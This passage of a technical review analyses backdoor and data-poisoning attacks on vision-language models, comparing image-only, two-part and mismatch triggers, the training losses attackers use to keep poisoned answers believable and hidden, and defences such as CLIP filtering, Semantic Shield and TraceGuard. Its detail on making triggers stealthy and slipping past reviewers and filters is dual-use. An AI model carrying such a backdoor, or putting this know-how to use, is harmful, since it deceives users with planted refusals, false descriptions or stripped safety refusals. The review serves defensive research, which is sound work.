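The other aims show much the same split. On LLaVA-1.5, Blended succeeded in more than 93% of tests for inserted text, removed safety refusals and false perception, and in 70.2% for the swapped concept. It succeeded less often on Qwen2.5-VL, at rates between 29.9% and 72.2%. *BackdoorVLM* notes that how well image triggers work depends on the model, but doesn't explain this difference.

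The patch's success rate never exceeded 37.2% on any aim, and even that figure overstates its effect, because the model also complied with some harmful requests without the patch. LLaVA-1.5 complied with 32.3% of harmful requests with the patch and 26.1% without it. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-VL, at 37.2% against 15.4%, so that model had at least begun to learn the patch.

### Is a larger trigger easier to learn?

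*BackdoorVLM* suggests that Blended and ImgTrojan succeed because they change a large area, which makes it easier for the model to connect the trigger with the planted answer. This is plausible because LLaVA-1.5's encoder divides a picture into 576 squares. The overlay changes all of them, while a 30-pixel patch at the model's input size overlaps only 9 to 16, and different ones if the patch moves.

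*BackdoorVLM* supports its explanation with Grad-CAM heatmaps, which highlight the regions of a picture that most influenced an output. The highlighting concentrated sharply on the patch in a model with a patch backdoor, but spread across the picture in a model with a Blended backdoor. The paper interprets this spread to mean that the model may need to detect only part of the overlay before it refuses.

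The maps are thin evidence, since they cover only two pictures and don't show whether part of the overlay is enough. Testing that would require showing the model only part of it. The patch map also can't explain why LLaVA-1.5 never refused after training with 1% poison, because it comes from a model that did refuse when the patch appeared, presumably one trained with more poison or for longer. If anything, the map suggests that the encoder registers the patch clearly.

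SIG is a counterexample within the benchmark, since it changes the whole picture and still failed. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to the models' robustness to frequency-domain triggers, but this mostly restates the result. The trigger's content may matter more than its area. LLaVA-1.5's encoder learned from captioned pictures, so a famous cartoon character could well produce stronger and more distinctive vectors than stripes. Blending in a meaningless pattern at the same strength used for Hello Kitty would test this.

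Zhang and colleagues got almost the opposite ranking. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 samples, of which 30 (1%) contained a trigger. The patch succeeded in 100% of tests, Blended in 87.5% and ISSBA in 57.0%. In the benchmark, the patch had failed even with 200 poisoned samples.

The two experiments differ in several ways. Zhang and colleagues trained only the projector, on question answering alone, and used a much smaller training set. They also always put the patch in the upper left corner, so the same few vectors carried it every time. The fixed position is probably an important reason for the different results, but the evidence is indirect. In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that when an older model, BLIP-2, wrote captions, a patch in random positions worked as well as one in a fixed corner (98.1% against 97.9%). But they had poisoned a tenth of the data, which may have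 been enough to hide any difference in difficulty.

The benchmark's further tests also suggest that LLaVA-1.5 can learn the moving patch, but slowly. When training continued for up to five passes through the same data, the patch's success rose quickly for aims that concern only the text of the answer, such as forced refusal, but stayed unreliable for aims that depend on what the picture shows. With five times as much poisoned data, the patch produced the refusal almost every time.

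Once a model has learned a patch, a very small part of the image can set off the backdoor. Lyu, Pang and colleagues set all the image vectors to zero except the 1% that contained the patch. The model still wrote the planted sentence, followed by a description of a man in a white shirt and black trousers. It gave the same description with no image information at all, which suggests that the patch alone triggered the planted sentence.

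### Do people's eyes and the model's agree?

An attacker wants a trigger that the model learns but people don't notice. A faint pattern is harder for a reviewer to see, but it also changes the image vectors less, so a well-hidden trigger should be harder to teach.

Experiments with faint noise support this. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) tested a backdoor in which different triggers produce different outputs. Noise of at most 8/255 failed because the image background easily masked it, while patches and other clearly visible triggers worked best. This attack requires more of its triggers than most do, because the model must distinguish them from one another as well as detect them.

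*BadToken* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used noise twice as strong in a simpler backdoor that replaces "dog" with "cat". The swap occurred in 80% of pictures with the noise, but also in 56% of pictures without it. With a patch as the trigger, the figures were 99% and 3%. The model trained on noise had learned to write "cat" too often and barely distinguished pictures with the noise from pictures without it. Because the noise covered the whole picture, this result also counts against the idea that a trigger covering a larger area is always easier to learn.

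The benchmark's results don't fit a simple trade-off, though, because the two triggers that failed are easy to see, as are the two that worked. SIG's wave has a mean squared change of about $40^2/2 = 800$, whereas noise limited to 8/255 can't exceed $8^2 = 64$. LLaVA-1.5 didn't learn the wave even though it is at least 12 times as strong as the noise by this measure.

Invisible triggers can succeed. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of their 3,000 samples, WaNet succeeded in at least 98% of tests on each of four datasets, and ISSBA in at least 92%. ISSBA did much worse with fewer poisoned samples, although its results were erratic. It succeeded in 57.0% of tests with 30 poisoned samples and 37.1% with 300, while the visible patch succeeded in at least 98.8% with either number.

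Hidden triggers thus seem to need more poisoned samples, which makes some published comparisons hard to interpret. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against six attacks, including WaNet and ISSBA, and chose a separate poisoning rate for each so that all would be strong. That is sensible for testing a defence, but the resulting high success rates don't show that the triggers are equally easy to learn.

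Similarly, larger patches succeeded more often. Lyu, Pang and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the data and measured success rates of 66.4% for a patch 5 pixels wide, 83.1% for 10 pixels, 97.9% for 20 and 100% for 30. In *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) poisoned half of the data in a related attack called VLOOD, and a 10-pixel patch succeeded 99.7% of the time. The attack in *TrojVLM* also worked with patches of noise at three strengths, the weakest of them barely visible.

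An attacker can therefore make up for a small or faint trigger by adding more poisoned samples. But each added sample also contains a rewritten answer, and a refusal to answer a harmless question is likely to stand out more than a little noise in a corner of the image.

### Keeping the rest of the answer sensible

An attack can have a high success rate even when the poisoned model's answers aren't believable. In a comparison by Lyu, Pang and colleagues, Blended made BLIP-2 write the planted sentence for every triggered picture. But after they removed that sentence, the remaining text had a captioning score of 4.5, against 113.5 for the clean model. A possible reason comes from later tests by Lyu, Yao and colleagues, in which Blended and their version of Shadowcast got identical low scores on all four measures of text quality. Both models were probably writing one stock text whatever the picture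 showed, which a user would quickly notice.

The test for inserted text in *BackdoorVLM* wouldn't detect this problem, because it checks only the end of the answer.

A training-level attacker can use extra loss terms to preserve the rest of the answer. TrojVLM plants a fixed word, sentence or web address at a random place in an otherwise correct caption. The ordinary loss struggles with such captions because the inserted words break up the sentence. The resulting models sometimes repeated the planted text or wrote nonsense about "eating a spoon". Lyu, Pang and colleagues therefore added a second term:

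$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\hat{e}_i, e_i)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss, $e_i$ is the vector of the correct token at position $i$, and $\hat{e}_i$ is the vector the model predicts there. The cosine is highest when the two vectors point the same way. The new term also rewards tokens with a similar meaning, whereas the ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the exact token.

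For the planted sentence, the new term modestly raised the captioning score on triggered pictures, from 108.4 to 114.3, but left the success rate at 97.9%.

The attacker in VLOOD has a copy of a clean model but not the data that its developers used. Lyu, Yao and colleagues trained on 3,000 public samples from another dataset and poisoned copies of the same 3,000. With the ordinary loss, the model wrote the planted phrase for 99.9% of triggered pictures, but also for 62.7% of clean ones, which would soon expose the attack. Their full objective is

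$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\big(\ell_c + \ell_{\text{keep}}\big) + \lambda\big(\ell_b + \ell_{\text{sense}}\big)$$

Here $\ell_c$ and $\ell_b$ are the ordinary losses on clean and poisoned samples. The term $\ell_{\text{keep}}$ penalises differences between the new and original models' answers to clean inputs, and $\ell_{\text{sense}}$ keeps the predicted word vectors close to the correct ones on poisoned inputs. The weight $\lambda$ changes during training to emphasise whichever kind of sample the model is handling worse.

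Added on its own, $\ell_{\text{keep}}$ erased the backdoor. The changing weight did the most to prevent false activations. By itself, it reduced them to 0.0% and kept the success rate at 99.9%, but captions of clean pictures got worse. With all the parts together, both rates stayed the same and the clean captions recovered. Some of the damage VLOOD repairs probably comes from its own high poisoning rate. In the benchmark, Blended with 1% poison caused no false activations on LLaVA-1.5, using only the ordinary loss.

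BadToken makes smaller changes to the answer. It can turn a red traffic light into a green one in an otherwise accurate description, or add a harmful recommendation after a correct diagnosis. Yuan and colleagues combine three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_b + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_c + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_e$$

$\mathcal{L}_b$ trains the model to make the planted change, $\mathcal{L}_c$ trains it to answer normally on clean pictures, and $\mathcal{L}_e$ keeps the image vectors close to those of a clean copy. For word swaps, $\mathcal{L}_b$ also includes triggered pictures that don't show the object in question, where the model has to answer normally. Without $\mathcal{L}_c$, the model wrote "cat" for "dog" in 90% of clean pictures. Without $\mathcal{L}_e$, the swap worked about as well as before, but a score for the wording of clean descriptions fell from 5.63 to 1.37.

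Across five pairs of words, BadToken succeeded in 97.4% of captions but only 65.2% of answers to questions. The gap was larger for added phrases, at 99.6% against 28.2%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the short answers in the question task, where a long addition fits badly. Each test set had only 100 pictures, so small differences between these rates mean little.

### Which part of the model learns the trigger?

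Forced refusal works with either the encoder or the language model frozen, as described earlier. *BackdoorVLM* ran the same test on LLaVA-1.5 for the other attack aims and other combinations of frozen and trained parts, with patched samples equal to 5% of the clean set. The table gives the success rates.

| Parts trained | Forced refusal | Inserted text | Removed safety refusals | Swapped concept | False perception |
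|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and projector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All three | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

The largest differences are in the last two columns. Training the encoder alone worked much better for false perception, while training the language model alone worked better for the swapped concept. This makes sense because false perception replaces everything the model sees, whereas swapping a concept changes a word in a sentence that otherwise fits the picture. *BackdoorVLM* states that success increases consistently as training extends to the language model and projector, but its figures for false perception don't follow that pattern.

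Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because elsewhere the benchmark reports 71.7% and 65.4% for the last two aims under what appear to be the same conditions as the third row.

The encoder also mattered in experiments by Yuan and colleagues. Their swap from dog to cat succeeded in 26% of tests when they froze the encoder and 98% when they trained it too. Freezing the encoder may therefore make word swaps harder, but the benchmark's 64.8% shows that this is not guaranteed.

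Controlling the training doesn't always give an attacker a stronger attack. When *BackdoorVLM* applied BadToken's loss to its own car-to-banana swap, the model made the swap in 25.7% of tests with the trigger and 20.3% of tests without it. The benchmark kept the original loss weights but used its own triggers and training setup, and the method may need retuning for each case.

The benchmark also included BadVision, the attack by Liu and Zhang that plants a backdoor in the encoder alone. It produced the false perception in 52.7% of tests, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training of the encoder. But it barely changed the model's behaviour on clean pictures, where the captioning score fell from 106.1 to 105.4. Ordinary training raised that score to 122.1, a shift that anyone comparing the model with the original could see.

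## What changes when the trigger is split between image and text?

Anyone who happens to upload a picture containing an image-only trigger sets off the backdoor. An attacker can make such accidents rarer with a multimodal trigger, which has one part in the image and one in the text. The planted behaviour should then appear only when both parts are present.

Suppose the car dealer wants the model to lie about dents only when the photograph shows the green sticker and the question contains "kindly assess". If one in 10,000 ordinary photographs shows such a sticker, one in 1,000 ordinary questions contains the phrase, and the two are independent, ordinary users will set off the backdoor about once in 10 million requests. A tester who tries odd stickers with normal questions, or odd phrases with normal photographs, won't find the backdoor.

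All of this depends on the model learning to require both parts. When *BackdoorVLM* tested this, the models had mostly learned only the text.

### How the attacks build the two parts

Walmer, Sikka and colleagues proposed two-part triggers in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021). Their attack, Dual-Key, pairs a fixed word in the question with a small patch in the image. The attacker computes the patch so that an image encoder represents it as something close to the answer the attacker wants. In the benchmark example that changes the answer from "car" to "banana", the patch's CLIP vector resembles that of the phrase "a photo of a banana".

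*VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the difficulty of learning ordinary image triggers when the encoder is frozen. If patched pictures don't have similar vectors, the language model has nothing consistent to connect with the planted answer. The attack therefore computes a patch that makes the vectors of patched pictures cluster together, away from those of other pictures. The text part of the trigger is a short string that the attacker improves character by character. Liang and colleagues report a 62.52% gain in success rate over earlier attacks. The benchmark describes its version of the patch as keeping the vectors close to those of clean pictures, which seems to conflict with isolating them, so it may have tested a slightly different attack.

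An overlapping group of researchers designed MABA's triggers to keep working when the user's data differ from the attacker's (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*). In the text, MABA puts rare symbols such as brackets next to important words. In the image, it blends a plain coloured shape into the regions that matter most for the correct answer, so that the trigger competes directly with the genuine evidence. The paper also has an image-only version, but the figures below are for the version that uses both text and image triggers.

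Part of the case for rare symbols in text triggers comes from a test at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. A six-character string with special symbols succeeded more than 99% of the time, while another six-character trigger succeeded only 4.78% of the time. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the rarity of the symbols, but the attacker had also optimised the successful string against a model, which could explain some of the gap.

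### Testing each part alone

*BackdoorVLM* trained models on about 200 samples containing both the image and text parts of the trigger, equal to 1% of the clean set, and tested each part separately. Its "simple" trigger combines a made-up word with the moving noise patch from the image-trigger tests. The table gives the success rates on LLaVA-1.5. Dual-Key has no entry for forced refusal because its patch needs a concept or picture to imitate.

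| Aim | Trigger | Text alone | Image alone | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced refusal | Simple | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Forced refusal | VL-Trojan | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Forced refusal | MABA | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Swapped concept | Simple | 74.2% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Swapped concept | Dual-Key | 22.6% | 9.7% | 36.4% |
| Swapped concept | VL-Trojan | 66.2% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
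| Swapped concept | MABA | 47.7% | 8.3% | 62.5% |

The image part of the trigger has practically no effect in attacks that force refusals, insert text, or remove safety refusals. Qwen2.5-VL behaved almost the same way.

The image part contributes more when the model has to swap a concept, but even there the two parts don't work as intended. If Dual-Key's word and patch acted as two independent triggers, their combined success rate would be

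$$1 - (1 - 0.226)(1 - 0.097) \approx 30.1\%$$

The measured 36.4% is only about six points higher. The image and text parts acted more like two weak triggers than like one trigger in two parts. The patch probably has some effect alone because its encoding already resembles that of a banana.

### Why the text wins

Every poisoned sample in this training data contains both the trigger word and the trigger patch, and the clean samples contain neither. Three rules therefore fit the data equally well: refuse when the word is present, refuse when the patch is present, or refuse only when both are. Training settles on whichever rule is quickest to learn.

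That is usually the word. It reaches the language model as the same vectors every time, while the patch has to pass through a frozen encoder, and its vectors vary with its position and the picture around it. Once the model has learned the word, it has little reason to learn anything else. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token and $z$ is that token's score before the scores become probabilities, then

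$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1 - p)$$

Once the word alone has raised the planted answer's probability $p$ to 0.99, the training gradient towards that answer is a hundredth of its maximum, so the model is very unlikely to learn to use the patch as part of the trigger.

The benchmark's longer training runs suggest that the word interferes with learning the patch. A weak patch could also explain the shorter runs' results, since LLaVA-1.5 didn't learn the simple trigger's patch at this poisoning rate even when it was the only trigger. But with up to five passes through the data, the model quickly learned the patch alone for aims such as forced refusal. When the word accompanied the patch, success with the image alone stayed near zero throughout.

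The benchmark didn't pair its trigger word with the faint cartoon overlay or the whole-picture trigger, both of which LLaVA-1.5 learned almost perfectly when each was used alone. Testing those pairings would be useful, because text may dominate less when the image trigger is strong.

### Adding samples with only one part

An attacker can rule out the text-only rule by adding samples that contain just the word, or just the patch, with normal answers. A model that refuses whenever it reads the word then gets a high loss on the word-only samples. *BackdoorVLM* made two such companions for every poisoned sample, with these results on LLaVA-1.5:

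| Aim | Trigger | Text alone | Image alone | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced refusal | Simple | 79.1% | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| Forced refusal | VL-Trojan | 9.3% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Forced refusal | MABA | 80.0% | 0.0% | 92.8% |
| Swapped concept | Simple | 23.2% | 0.0% | 26.8% |
| Swapped concept | Dual-Key | 3.9% | 1.5% | 24.7% |
| Swapped concept | VL-Trojan | 2.1% | 0.0% | 62.6% |
| Swapped concept | MABA | 2.6% | 1.8% | 46.5% |

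VL-Trojan nearly requires both the image and text parts of its trigger. When used to remove safety refusals, it succeeds 0.1% of the time with the text alone and 99.3% of the time with both parts.

The simple trigger doesn't improve in this way. Its text part alone still causes forced refusal nearly 80% of the time, and adding the patch makes almost no difference, probably because LLaVA-1.5 still hadn't learned to detect it. Half of the samples containing the word have the attacker's answer and half have a normal one. A model that can't detect the patch can't tell these groups apart, so it can do no better than give each answer about half the probability, and small differences decide which one it writes. This would also explain why success with both parts varies so much between aims, from 81.7% for forced refusal down to 24.0% for removed safety refusals.

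VL-Trojan's patch differs from the simple one in that the attacker optimises it and always puts it in the same corner. The benchmark doesn't test these differences separately, so a plain patch in a fixed position might work just as well.

The result also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-VL, companions made even the simple trigger work as a two-part trigger for forced refusal. The attack succeeded 9.8% of the time with the text alone and 93.6% with both the text and the patch, yet the same patch had succeeded only 5.2% of the time as the sole trigger. The companions may help because they give the model pairs of samples that differ only in the patch, which makes the patch much harder to ignore.

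The companion samples also increase how much data the attacker has to contribute. This still counts as a 1% poisoning rate in the benchmark, but 200 poisoned samples with two companions each make 600 samples, or 3% of the clean set. The companions have normal answers, so a reviewer who compares answers with pictures has no reason to object to them. However, the odd word now appears in 400 samples instead of 200.

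### When the mismatch itself is the trigger

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes BadSem, which forces the model to use both inputs in a different way, by making the trigger a mismatch between the question and the picture. A question about a red curtain sets off the backdoor if the curtain in the picture is white, but a question about a red bus gets a normal answer if the bus is red. Neither the word "red" nor the white curtain is a trigger on its own, so the model can't succeed by learning just one of them.

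The attacker creates the mismatch by changing a word in the question or editing the picture, then writes a fixed word as the answer. With 250 poisoned samples alongside 5,000 clean ones, the attack succeeded in more than 99% of tests on four models when the question was changed, and in 91% to 99% when the picture was edited. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success because Zhong and colleagues tried several mismatches on each picture and counted a success if any of them worked.

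Zhong and colleagues' transfer tests help check whether models learn the mismatch or traces that editing might leave in the pictures. Models trained on pictures with swapped objects still gave the planted word in 93% to almost 100% of tests with unedited pictures and altered questions, so editing traces can't explain those results. The evidence is weaker for recoloured pictures. On one of the two datasets, success on Llama 3.2 Vision fell from 95.0% to 40.2% when the test used altered questions instead.

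The backdoors also transferred poorly between types of mismatch. One trained on mismatched colours rarely responded to mismatched objects, and vice versa, with success rates between 1% and 21%.

False activations on matching questions were rare for objects, at 1.1% or less with 100 poisoned samples, but reached 6.8% for colours on LLaVA-1.5. Adding ordinary colour questions with correct answers reduced these false activations, much as companions do for the other attacks.

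People often make mistakes about pictures. Zhong and colleagues mention children who call every tablet an iPad, colour-blind users and blurry photographs. They present these as realistic ways for the backdoor to be triggered, but such accidents are a serious weakness for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. If one question in a hundred contained the right kind of mismatch between question and image, a service answering 10,000 questions a day could give the planted word about 100 times a day. Users would complain about answers like the one in a published example, where the model replies "Bomb" to a question about the colour of a tie.

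### What a defender can search for

If a two-part trigger effectively depends only on its text, a defender doesn't need to examine the images to find it. A developer can look for strange words or symbols that recur in the instructions, and someone testing the finished model can try suspicious words with any picture. The made-up word, VL-Trojan's nonsense string and MABA's brackets are unusual enough that such a search is worthwhile.

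A trigger that is an ordinary word is harder to find by searching, but users are more likely to type it by accident. In the benchmark, the text part of Dual-Key's trigger is the word "Consider" at the start of the question. Without companions, this word alone made LLaVA-1.5 describe the attacker's picture in 97.0% of tests for false perception. Anyone who started a question with "Consider" would probably discover the problem, even if the image had no patch.

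Companions make testing harder but don't always defeat it. VL-Trojan's string alone still forced a refusal 9.3% of the time. If each attempt had that chance independently, a tester who tried the string with ten pictures would see at least one refusal with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.093)^{10} \approx 62\%$$

At the 0.1% rate measured for removed safety refusals, the same ten attempts would almost certainly show nothing. The tester would also have to suspect the string before trying it.

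BadSem has no recurring string or pattern to search for, so a defender would have to check whether each question fits its picture. Zhong and colleagues confirmed each mismatch when building their dataset by taking a majority vote of three vision-language models, and a defender could try the same check.

Few studies have tested detectors on these triggers. *BackdoorVLM* lists detection of poisoned data as not yet supported, and the MABA paper largely omits defences. Zhong and colleagues tried a cautionary system prompt and further training on 500 clean samples, but neither is a detector. The prompt didn't help, and the extra training lowered the attack's success rate by at most about ten percentage points. Any estimate of how well existing detectors would find a trigger that requires both the image and the text is therefore mostly a guess.

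### Planted through text, activated through an image

Filtering the text of users' questions can also miss an attack because, as Wang and colleagues showed in *Under the Skin*, an altered image can set off a backdoor that an attacker planted through text.

Researchers fine-tuned 13 models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families on text-only data, normally 200 clean prompts and a triggered copy of each. They combined four planted behaviours, including refusals and insults, with four text triggers to make 16 backdoored versions of each model. The person activating the backdoor alters an image so that some of its vectors resemble those of the trigger word, which requires knowing the model's parameters and the original trigger.

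For most of the reported success rates, Wang and colleagues replaced some of the image's vectors directly with the trigger's vectors, which is easier than finding a picture that produces them. With a made-up word as the trigger and a tenth of the vectors replaced, refusals to describe ordinary photographs rose from 0% to 100% on four models, including both sizes of Gemma-3, but only from 1% to 2% on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna. Three other models refused every time even without a trigger, so the test can't show whether the trigger works on them. On the smaller Gemma-3, replacing a single vector produced refusals in 99% of cases.

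The paper's headline improvement of up to 330% over the original trigger seems to come from a case where that trigger was weak. On the smaller Gemma-3, one text trigger produced insults for only 18.5% of photographs, while ten inserted vectors did so for 80%.

Finding a real picture was much harder. Wang and colleagues searched for altered versions of 100 photographs in each of eight backdoored models. The search succeeded for all the photographs in one model, 83% in another, 48% in a third, 4% in each of two more, and none in the remaining three. One of the 4% results was for the smaller Gemma-3, with the same trigger and planted refusal that had worked every time with inserted vectors. The language model evidently responds to the right vectors from either source, but the encoder often can't produce them from a slightly altered photograph, at least within the limits of that search.

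Wang and colleagues argue that conventional defences would miss the attack, but they don't run a detector to check. Their best example of an altered picture looks almost unchanged, though they chose it because the contrast with a more general search method was unusually clear.

A model's design can also block this route. Llama 3.2 Vision keeps image vectors out of the word sequence and feeds them to the language model through separate cross-attention layers. When Wang and colleagues replaced image vectors in this model with the trigger's vectors, the attack had no effect, however many they replaced. The trigger word still worked in the text, with a 100% success rate for two of the four refusal backdoors.

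## Which poisoned samples can be found in the training data?

A developer who collects training data can inspect it before training. The table lists the main checks and the poisoned samples that each should catch or miss. Researchers have tested some of these expectations, while others are based only on reasoning.

| Check | Should catch | Should miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | Refusals of harmless requests, odd trigger words, added advertisements | Truthful text, as in Shadowcast and CBV | Argued |
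| Looking at the image | Patches, strong overlays, one picture used many times | Faint noise, slight warping, skilful redrawing | Mostly argued |
| Scoring how well text and image match | Answers that contradict the whole picture | Clean-label samples, small changes to a correct answer | Measured |
| Searching for repeated answers | Fixed refusals, fixed phrases | Clean-label samples with varied text | Partly measured |
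| Studying how a trained model responds to each sample | Patches with one fixed answer | Probably overlays and attacks without a trigger | Measured only for patches |

### What a reviewer could notice

The forced refusal in *BackdoorVLM* should be among the easiest attacks to find by reading. About 200 of its 20,200 training samples contain the same refusal of an ordinary request, so a reviewer who read 300 samples at random would find about three. An advertisement at the end of a correct answer is less conspicuous because web captions often contain advertising. The reviewer has to compare the text with the picture to notice that "banana" has replaced "car".

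A reviewer may mistake a cartoon overlay used as an image trigger for a watermark. Software that searches for duplicate images should find ImgTrojan's repeated picture more reliably than a person. None of the experiments on vision-language models described so far involved reviewers searching a training set for poisoned samples, so both of these are guesses.

### Does the text match the picture?

Software can compare each text with its picture. The simplest method measures how similar the vectors from CLIP's image encoder $\phi$ and text encoder $\psi$ are. The score for image $x$ and text $t$ is

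$$s(x,t) = \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t)\big)$$

and the curator discards the pairs with the lowest scores. Developers already do this to improve data quality. The open dataset LAION-400M, for example, consists of 400 million pairs that passed a CLIP filter.

*VDC* (2023) describes a more elaborate check, which generates questions about the image, has a multimodal model answer them from the image, and compares the answers with the label. It assumes that the image and text don't match in poisoned and mislabelled samples. Guo and colleagues also argue that this mismatch makes dirty-label samples easy to detect, although they didn't test this with a filter.

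When the car dealer pairs the answer "light scratches" with a photograph of a crushed door, the sample should get a low score. In the clean-label version of his attack, the photograph does show light scratches, so the score should be high.

Shadowcast alters a photograph of Biden so that its vectors are nearly the same as those of a photograph of Trump. A filter that compares images with their texts using the attacker's own encoder would in effect compare a text about Biden with a picture of Trump, and might detect a mismatch that no person could see. If the filter uses a different encoder, the result depends on how well the alteration carries over to that encoder.

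*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of filter on poisoned samples from published attacks. The table gives the share of poisoned samples that each filter removed and, in brackets, the share of clean samples.

| Attack | Type | CLIP score | VDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Trojan | Dirty-label | 96.6% (4.6%) | 86.2% (16.2%) |
| TrojVLM | Dirty-label | 6.6% (3.5%) | 18.4% (20.1%) |
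| BadSem | Dirty-label | 13.2% (4.7%) | 32.4% (10.7%) |
| Shadowcast | Clean-label | 0.0% (5.2%) | 14.0% (23.4%) |
| CBV | Strictly clean-label | 7.6% (4.9%) | 8.0% (10.6%) |

Against Shadowcast, both filters did worse than discarding samples at random, removing a smaller share of the poisoned samples than of the clean ones. A typical Shadowcast pair matched somewhat less well than a typical clean pair, as expected from the argument about encoders, but very few scored low enough to stand out. These poisoned samples were effective, since the attack succeeded in 97% of tests before filtering.

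The CBV result is much weaker evidence because the attack succeeded only 4.4% of the time in this reproduction, compared with the 85.8% that Guo and colleagues reported for captions on LLaVA-1.5. The pictures that Li and colleagues tested may therefore lack whatever makes the attack work.

Dirty-label samples can also pass a filter that scores how well the text matches the image. The score depends on how much of the text is wrong, so one false word in a long caption changes it very little. TrojVLM inserts a phrase into an otherwise correct caption, and most of the text still fits the image. VL-Trojan's planted answers presumably fit their images much less closely.

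### Matching the text to parts of the picture

Ishmam and Thomas's method, Semantic Shield, builds matching into the training of contrastive image-text models. A language model lists visual features that a picture with a given caption should contain, such as paws or fur for a dog. Training links these features to regions of the picture and penalises the image-text model for relying on regions that match none of them. A trigger patch should match none, because it covers unrelated parts of different pictures.

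The method also gives each pair a weight $\lambda_i$ according to how well its picture matches the listed features. If $\ell_i$ is the ordinary contrastive loss for pair $i$, training minimises a loss proportional to

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, \ell_i$$

Poorly matching pairs therefore count for less, and nobody has to decide which ones to delete.

Ishmam and Thomas tested the Semantic Shield defence on a training set in which 0.01% of the pairs were poisoned. Without a defence, a patch made the attacker's caption the top search result for 90.7% of triggered images on the COCO dataset. Two nearly invisible triggers, WaNet and BPP, succeeded on 100%. Semantic Shield reduced the rates to 0.9% for the patch and zero for the other two. With CleanCLIP, an earlier defence that realigns the image and text encoders separately, the rates were 5.4% for the patch, 8.2% for WaNet and 36.1% for BPP.

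The weights seem to matter most for triggers that cover the whole picture, where there is no single region to ignore. With BPP, the attacker's caption still appeared among the top ten results for 36.2% of images without the weights, and for none with them.

All these poisoned pairs had false captions, such as a caption about a boat beside a picture of a dog. A truthful caption would match its picture's features, so the weights should give little protection against clean-label samples, though Ishmam and Thomas didn't test any.

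Ishmam and Thomas found that the Semantic Shield defence reduced how often the attacker's target appeared in the top five results from 57.2% to 1.1% for one targeted poisoning attack on COCO. But when Li and colleagues tested it against the same family of attack on the same dataset, that rate rose by about 25 percentage points. Against another attack, BadCLIP, Semantic Shield reduced the attack's success rate by 19 points but also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 24 points. The two teams may have trained their models differently, but the gap is too large to treat Ishmam and Thomas's figures as typical.

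### Comparing samples with one another

The matching filters judge each pair separately. TraceGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues propose, compares samples across the dataset, because an attack needs many poisoned samples that push the model in the same direction. Let $z$ be a pattern that some of the poisoned samples share, such as a phrase or a link between two concepts. Its approximate contribution to the attack is

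$$I(z) = -p_z\, \langle \nabla J, \bar{g}_z \rangle$$

where $p_z$ is the share of poisoned samples with the pattern, $J$ measures how strongly the model shows the planted behaviour, and $\bar{g}_z$ is the average training gradient of those samples. An attacker could make the contribution smaller by using the pattern less often or by letting the gradients cancel out, but either would weaken the attack.

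The curator doesn't know the pattern or the gradients, so TraceGuard uses public encoders to look for indirect signs of them. One sign is how often a short piece of text recurs in the dataset, which should expose fixed refusals and planted phrases. The full filter removed every TrojVLM sample and no clean ones, and got the same result with four other pairs of encoders. That consistency makes sense if the filter identifies the samples by their repeated phrase, since counting phrases doesn't require an encoder.

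Counting phrases doesn't help with Shadowcast, whose texts vary. At a threshold that removes 5% of clean samples, this measure alone caught 2% of the poisoned ones. A measure that compares neighbours caught 90% at the same threshold. It starts at one sample, moves to samples with similar images, and from there to samples with similar texts. It then does the same in the opposite order and measures how far the two results differ:

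$$D(i) = \lVert (P_x P_y)_i - (P_y P_x)_i \rVert_2$$

The matrix $P_x$ contains the weights for moving between samples with similar images, and $P_y$ contains those for samples with similar texts. The subscript $i$ selects the row for one sample. From an unaltered photograph of Biden, moving by either image or text similarity should lead mainly to other samples about Biden. From an altered photograph, image similarity may lead to different kinds of samples than text similarity does.

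TraceGuard combines six such measures and decides how much of the dataset to remove. It removed all the Shadowcast samples and 7.4% of the clean ones, and the attack's success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%. At these rates, if 1% of a dataset were poisoned, the filter would discard about seven clean samples for every poisoned one. It also caught 90% of the CBV samples, but that attack had barely worked even before filtering, so this is weak evidence of how well the filter would detect CBV at full strength.

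TraceGuard's success against Shadowcast depends heavily on the encoder. With two other versions of CLIP, it caught only 2% and 3% of the poisoned samples. With a third, it caught them all but threw away half of the clean data. A developer facing an unknown attack has no obvious way to choose the right encoder. The filter also removed 5% to 20% of the samples in datasets that contained no poison, so a flagged sample is weak evidence of an attack.

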